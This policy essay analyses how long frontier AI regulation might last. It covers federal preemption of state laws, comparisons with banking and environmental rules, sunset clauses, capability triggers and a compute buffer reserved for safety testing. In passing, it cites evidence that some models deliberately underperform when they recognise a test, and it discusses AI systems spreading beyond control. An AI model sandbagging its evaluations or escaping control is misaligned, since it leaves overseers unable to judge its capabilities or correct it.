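Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, if valid, would displace state laws on developers' duties regarding transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, so companies would no longer have to follow them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the sponsors want to displace. States would keep their general laws and their rules on protecting minors, on people and firms that use AI, and on state purchasing.

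Without federal preemption, opponents of these rules have to persuade California, New York and Illinois separately to weaken their laws. If each state had a 20% chance of badly weakening its law within ten years, and the three decisions were independent, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.8% (0.2^3). With a single federal law in their place that carried the same risk, the chance of losing protection everywhere would be 20%. The real gap is smaller, because the same companies lobby in every state and the same quiet period would affect all of them. But a developer that sells nationwide has to meet the strictest state's rules at least for its business there, so even one surviving law can have a wide effect.

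Under Section 9, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations". A state might argue that "new" exempts laws already in force, but the sponsors' summary counts against that reading. Section 9 also has no start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the act became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. If courts applied it to existing laws, California's duties could end months before the federal ones began. And if the Under Secretary delayed licensing verifiers, no state could require verification in the meantime.

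Supporters of a single national standard have reasonable arguments. Catastrophic risks cross state lines, and Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle these risks. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that states may define AI products differently and that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Obernolte and his co-sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

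The trade association CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions. Because the estimate covers state AI laws in general, its costs to small businesses and savings from faster adoption are weak evidence about frontier safety laws, which apply to a few very large developers and resemble one another.

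Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accepts that a federal law could bring consistency but wants it to match the strongest state protections. A compromise called floor preemption would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If federal enforcement later faded, the stricter state laws would still apply. But companies would face more than one set of rules, and courts might have to decide which law was more protective.

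The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

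Federal pressure can still stop a state bill before it becomes law. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won a primary against a sitting state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

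### The position in Congress

Congress has rejected broad preemption of state AI laws before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom concludes that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

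The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but in early September it was still in committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version that would use floor preemption, which leaves stricter state laws in force. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, it would also require more incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill would then protect state laws better but lack the Republican partner on whom the sponsors' case for a lasting law depended.

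On 4 December AP reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on preempting state laws or on what a final law should include. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, was more optimistic than a year earlier, partly because the new state laws were putting pressure on Congress. A federal law that preempted them would remove that pressure.

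Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. They will usually need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. If Trump vetoes it, they will need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him.

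## What the cases share and what could carry over to frontier AI

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI can compare how nine sets of rules have fared, six of them in older industries. For each set, it matters who could undo the rules and what happened if nobody acted.

| Case | Who could undo the rule | If nobody acted | How it eroded or held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countercyclical bank buffer | The national authority | The rate stayed where it was, often at zero | Mostly small before 2020, but steady in countries that chose a positive rate for ordinary times |
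| Intervention in weak banks | Congress | Regulators had to step in once capital fell below a line | In force since 1991, but the triggers often came too late |
| Chemical security | One senator, at a renewal deadline | The rules ended | Lapsed in July 2023 |
| Offshore drilling split | The Interior Secretary | The split stayed | A later Secretary merged leasing and safety again in 2026 |
| Nuclear regulator | Congress for the separation, the president for control of the commissioners | The separation stayed | The law stands, but the White House now reviews draft rules |
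| Air quality limits | EPA, on health grounds | The limit stayed, and reviews ran late until somebody sued | EPA tightened the fine-particle limit twice, but clean-up is slow |
| AI companies' commitments | The company | The commitment stayed | Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and OpenAI added a clause about rivals |
| EU AI Act | Parliament and the Council | Duties began on fixed dates | Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose models |
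| US frontier AI rules | The president for the 2023 order, state legislatures or Congress for state laws | The rules stayed | Trump revoked the order within 15 months; California's law is in force |

### What the lasting rules have in common

A rule that stays in force until someone acts against it should outlast one that ends by itself. The chemical rules, the only ones in the table with an end date, fit this pattern. But the other eight could be undone only by a deliberate act, and some still ended quickly. One signature ended the separation of offshore leasing from safety, and another ended the 2023 executive order on AI.

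The number of people or institutions that must agree to end a rule better explains which rules survived. A single senator, Secretary, president or company could end each of the rules that disappeared. Ending most of the surviving rules would have required the consent of several bodies. For example, Congress would have to pass a law to repeal the 1991 bank triggers or to put nuclear promotion and safety back in one agency.

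Several bodies can still agree to weaken a rule. Congress raised the size threshold for strict bank supervision in 2018, and the European Parliament and the Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in under eight months. In both cases the executive had recommended the change and companies stood to gain from it.

The bank buffer is an exception in the other direction. A national authority can cut its rate alone, yet countries that had promised a positive rate kept it through years when the formula mostly gave zero. A central bank has no competitors of its own, and foreign supervisors apply its rate to their own banks. This seems a more likely explanation than the promises being public, since Anthropic's pledge was public too. Most of these promises are only a few years old.

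Statutes protect an agency's structure better than its conduct, and the nuclear regulator is an example. The chemical programme lapsed even though it was also created by statute.

Outsiders who can enforce a rule seem to matter most when an agency has to keep making new decisions. Lawsuits forced EPA to finish late reviews, and a court refused to strike down EPA's 2024 limit when the agency itself asked it to. The 1991 bank triggers have lasted with much less outside help, perhaps because fixed thresholds need less enforcement. The fine-particle limit comes closest to having all three protections, and it has become stricter over three decades without a disaster to prompt the changes.

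Nine cases are too few to prove any of this, and the AI rules are very new. The bank triggers also lasted even though they failed at their main goal.

### Should AI laws expire?

Many people who write about AI law want it to be temporary. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that legislators who hurry will get the details wrong and that the mistakes will last, because companies adapt to a statute and then depend on it. They expect compute thresholds written for the largest models to cover many ordinary ones. Bad rules can also spread. California's furniture flammability rule became in effect a national standard, which made potentially toxic flame retardants common. With a sunset clause, each AI rule would expire unless evidence justified renewing it.

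Other writers add reasons specific to AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that AI may need a completely different regime once the technology stabilizes. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that very specific rules can become a trap if progress stops depending on ever larger training runs, because many more companies might then build frontier models. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) says that laws like California's new law on independent testing of frontier models become outdated almost immediately.

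These arguments show that AI laws need updating, but not that they need an end date. If a compute threshold covers too many models, an agency with the power to change it, such as the European Commission, can raise it while the duties stay in force.

The claim that rules persist through inertia is also open to question. The Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets*, from the 1990s, argued that bureaucracies and the groups that benefit from a regulation will keep it alive whatever its merits. That fits the old cap on bank deposit interest well. But the 2023 executive order lasted less than 15 months, Anthropic revised its policy seven times in under three years, and the EU changed its AI Act before many of its duties took effect. Statutes like California's may last longer, though none has existed long enough to tell.

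Supporters also admit that renewal often goes badly. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier describes legislators who win votes for a law by promising a serious review, then make the law permanent without one. Companies also cannot plan if they don't know whether a law will survive. Frazier wants the law to set clear criteria and independent researchers to apply them. This would improve the evidence at renewal, but probably would not have saved the chemical programme.

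Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will do the work that good temporary laws require, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision. They would rather rely on courts, which can apply old doctrines such as negligence and product defects to new facts. Courts are well suited to cases such as a chatbot defaming someone, but much less useful when the harm is so large that the company responsible could never pay for it. For new systemic risks, Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes.

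Expiry dates make more sense for the government's powers than for companies' duties. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a reporting and safety system for AI that borrows from the Basel III bank rules. He worries that a government could use such a system to spy on companies or punish those out of favour, so he wants the legislature to reauthorise it periodically. A government that wants to keep such powers then has to bargain for renewal, as it did over the Patriot Act. If a safety duty had an expiry date, a company that wanted it gone would not have to bargain, because the duty would lapse unless the legislature renewed it.

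### Triggers based on capability

The legal scholars Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that Congress tends to pass too few laws against future harms and will find it hard to strengthen the ones it does pass. They therefore want Congress to build in automatic triggers that update a law without another vote. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) propose the same for AI. Strict requirements would take effect when models reach certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still support such a law, because it would demand little if progress turned out to be slow.

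The 1991 bank triggers relied on capital, which falls only after the damage has begun. Capability tests should give earlier warning, but they cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability, so Bengio and colleagues want any line to have a large safety margin. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) suggests using "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. Standards bodies would define these skills for all companies and update the list.

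A trigger also fails if nobody has built the test it depends on. The AI company Magic addresses this in its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If its models pass set scores on ordinary benchmarks before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, Magic will stop development until the tests are ready. In a law, a clause like this would give companies a reason to build tests early.

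*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that open-ended standards may be better than preset triggers, because regulators could act on information nobody had thought to specify. That is an advantage with a technology this unpredictable. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had discretion and still acted late. Like the 1991 bank law, an AI law could set fixed thresholds and also let officials treat an unsafe developer as if it had already crossed one.

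### Waiting until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on AI regulation, propose an "automatability trigger" in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). A rule would take effect only once AI systems could do most of the compliance work cheaply, for example by testing models and writing the required reports. Compute thresholds ensure that only rich companies pay for compliance, whereas this trigger would cap the cost for everyone. It would also give developers reason to expect a market for compliance tools.

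Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would start one month after the Commerce Secretary found that a testing tool existed with these features:

- it wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models;
- it misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- it costs no more than $10,000 per model and is available to every company on fair terms;
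- it explains its result clearly enough for a person to check.

The figures are only illustrative, but evidence that meets them would be hard to get. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on about 300 such models without a single miss (0.99^300 is about 5%), and nobody should have that many dangerous models. If the Secretary took the condition literally, the law might never take effect. Accepting weaker evidence would bring back the discretion that the trigger was meant to limit.

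O'Keefe and Frazier concede the more basic weakness that dangerous capabilities may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. Some tasks would also stay expensive, such as guarding a data centre or waiting a fixed period before release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues instead that safety rules should follow demonstrated capabilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Being caught unprepared would be far worse than building tests too early.

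A backstop would remove much of the danger. The rule could start when the tool exists or when a model reaches a stated capability, whichever comes first, with a final date in case neither happens. The delay could also apply only to smaller companies, because the largest developers can afford human testers now.

"Sunrise clauses", which Dickinson and Frazier also support, need a backstop for the same reason. Under such a clause, a law takes effect only when the regulator can enforce it. This would prevent empty paperwork, but a government could avoid the law by not funding the regulator, much as delays in setting up national authorities helped to postpone the EU AI Act's duties.

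### A buffer for AI

Mehta wants safety requirements to tighten when AI capabilities surge and relax when progress slows, as the bank buffer is supposed to do with credit. A simple version would make each frontier developer reserve part of its computing power for safety testing. Suppose the share depends on how fast an index of AI capability is growing, in points per year:

- at 10 points or less, the share is 2%;
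- between 10 and 20 points, it is 2 + 4 × (growth − 10) / 10;
- at 20 points or more, it is 6%.

The numbers are invented, as is the developer in the table, which spends $5 billion a year on computing.

| Growth of the index (points a year) | Share reserved (%) | Reserve ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 140 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 300 |
| 25 | 6.0 | 300 |

The 2% minimum copies the positive neutral rate for banks, so nobody has to argue for testing in a calm year. Even 6% would be small compared with the third or more of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues ask for, although their figure covers safety research as well as testing.

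In Mehta's version, a public index would measure how fast the combined risk of the leading developers' models was rising. Officials would have the same guided discretion that led European bank buffers to bear almost no relation to the formula. An AI buffer would be safer if increases were automatic and officials could only add to them.

Unlike a bank's capital buffer, the safety testing reserve should stay where it is or rise in a crisis. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) calls for authorities to release the buffer promptly under stress, which works because capital absorbs losses. Safety testing doesn't absorb losses, and a release after a serious AI incident would cut testing just when developers need more of it to find out what went wrong.

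Speed is also an incomplete measure of danger. If models became extremely capable and then stopped improving, the formula would drop to 2% even though the models were as dangerous as before and more people were using them. Mehta would relax the rules at such times because he thinks they would survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten. He may be right, but the minimum should then depend on how capable models already are.

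Mehta's measure of a single model's risk has a related fault. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1. One compares the model's autonomy with that of the most autonomous system so far, and the other compares its reach with that of the most widely used. A hypothetical model with a computing figure of 100, an autonomy score of 1 and a reach score of 0.5 would score 50. If a rival then released a system twice as autonomous, the first model's autonomy score would fall to 0.5 and its total to 25, though the model itself had not changed. The trend used to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap drifts upwards in much the same way during a long boom.

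A saturated benchmark would disable the trigger. Suppose the index is a test with a maximum of 100, and the best models score 60, 78, 96 and 98 in successive years. The index grows 18 points in each of the first two intervals, so the share is 5.2%. It then grows only 2 points and the share falls to 2%, because the test has run out of hard questions. This is a realistic risk because GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test for exploiting known software flaws.

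Companies could also game the index. They usually want high scores, but under this rule the leading developers would save money by looking slow. A developer could keep its best model for internal use or test it carelessly. Mehta also cites evidence that some models deliberately do worse when they recognise a test. Counting only the computing power spent on testing would encourage waste, because a developer could run the same test thousands of times. Mehta would weight testers' hours by their independence and their access to the model, and discount repeated work.

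Bank regulators have a partial answer to gaming. A large bank can use its own models to calculate its risk-weighted assets, but under the latest Basel rules the total may not fall below 72.5% of the standard method's result. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. An AI regulator could set a similar floor under developers' own risk scores. It could also set the share at the maximum of 6% whenever the index is saturated or missing. Developers would complain about paying for a bad test, which would give them a reason to want a better one.

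*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), a paper on economic policy, similarly concludes that no single benchmark score can govern a capability threshold. It recommends a set of measures that trigger different responses. For a safety buffer, an index could set the basic share, and a dangerous result on any one test could raise it immediately. Mehta proposes such a combination.

### How often to review AI rules

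OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026 and classified another as Critical in September. Several such steps could happen between reviews held every four years, like the main ones under the EU AI Act. But very frequent full reviews would probably run late, since the EPA takes six to ten years to complete reviews due every five.

It would be more practical to review different parts of the law on different schedules. The Basel Committee advises authorities to make buffer decisions at least quarterly, because most of their data arrive quarterly. AI regulators could update test lists and thresholds just as often. Mehta wants companies' reporting requirements reviewed at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. The legislature could examine the law's aims and the regulator's powers every four or five years. Notice periods would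 also have to be shorter. Banks get up to a year to raise capital, but a developer can move computing power to testing much faster.

Frequent reviews aren't always useful. Frazier reports that nine US federal agencies examined more than 1,300 rules between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they had revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. He concludes that statutes probably need correction just as often, but this inference is weak because the 90% includes mere clarifications. The difference between the two periods does suggest that reviews achieve little when an administration isn't interested in them. An AI law should therefore let outsiders sue over a missed review, as the Clean Air Act does, and state whether reviews are meant to keep people safe or save money.

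### Keeping the regulator apart from promotion

Separating safety from promotion carries over to AI more easily than the buffer does, because it doesn't require measuring capability. The main candidates to oversee frontier AI in the United States and Europe are part of bodies that also promote the industry. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export control bureau could collect safety reports while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models. He admits that neither can force companies to report incidents and that the government currently puts innovation first.

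A separate agency created by statute would be harder to merge back. But an AI regulator would be easier to deprive of expertise than most regulators, because anyone able to evaluate a frontier model could probably earn far more at the company that built it.

*Radical Optionality* recommends building the government's expertise and legal powers now and avoiding heavy regulation until it is clearly needed. This would cost companies little, and Congress might find it easier to agree on than strict duties. But if Congress chose this strategy, it would need to protect the agency's staff and budget as carefully as it would protect a rule, since the chemical security programme lost most of its staff in a year.

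### Rivalry as a cause of erosion

In the regulatory cycle, rules erode because of fading memories and organised interests, but AI rules may weaken mainly because of competition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Trump administration made winning the global AI race, particularly against China, its priority and set out to remove regulation it saw as an obstacle. Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for dropping its pause pledge. Neither change followed a long calm after a disaster.

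Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the argument that a country or company that slows down alone loses its lead without making the world safer, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so moving faster gives only a short lead. He also argues that clear rules help companies by reducing uncertainty.

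The shrinking gap also supports the other side, because if rivals catch up within months, rules in one country cannot keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long. Much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. His argument is most convincing about the domestic benefits of safeguards, because a government that drops them still faces the danger from its own companies' models, whatever its rivals do.

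Competition and calm probably reinforce each other. Anthropic gave up its pledge in February 2026 but delayed its next model in November, after the summer's incidents. Competition had not eased much, but public attention had grown. If that attention explains the delay, arguments based on competition will become more persuasive again as people forget the incidents.

Bank supervisors solved part of this problem by applying one another's buffer rates, and the Basel Committee stresses that this transfers no power between countries. Under an equivalent arrangement for AI, each country would apply its safeguards to every model offered to its users, wherever the developer is based. This could work for commercial services, but not for military systems or for models whose weights anyone can download.

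Agreements between countries would need a way to detect cheating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends preparing verification tools now and giving officials closer oversight of data centres that automate AI research, including options to pause particular work there. Verification would be harder than in banking, where auditors can check that a bank's accounts balance. Mehta points out that AI capability has no such accounts. Computing use may be easier to monitor than capability, but it is a worse guide to danger.

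### If the first disaster cannot be repaired

The regulatory cycle depends on a disaster that people survive and learn from. Bengio and colleagues fear that people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI systems, and then there might be no chance to write better rules. Mehta notes that a central bank can lend to the whole banking system if banks' buffers fail, but nobody could do anything similar for an AI system that had spread out of control.

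Suppose, hypothetically, that the yearly chance of such a disaster is 1% without a strict rule. A legislature that waits 20 years for proof then accepts an 18% chance of disaster (1 − 0.99^20). If the damage can be repaired, people can learn from the disaster which rule they needed. If it can't, they have to learn from smaller incidents, and the law has to make sure they do. For instance, it could require a public investigation and a decision on new safeguards within a fixed time after any serious loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have qualified. Relying on public alarm to prompt a response is risky because the alarm can pass before legislators act, as it did in the summer of 2010.

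The possibility of an irreparable disaster does not justify every strict rule. Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how extreme risks would arise. Strict rules can also do lasting harm. O'Keefe and Frazier note that lost growth compounds over the years, and Mehta fears that a hostile government would inherit a system that a benign one had built. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* asks policymakers to weigh the danger of unchecked progress against the risk that new powers will be abused and the harm from delay.

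Requiring safety cases would avoid some of these costs. In a safety case, the developer must show, through claims others can test, that its plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Bengio and colleagues point out that this is easier when a model can do little. The work would therefore stay light if AI progress stalled, and companies would have less reason to campaign against the rule. If progress continued, developers would have to prove more with each model, even without a recent disaster.
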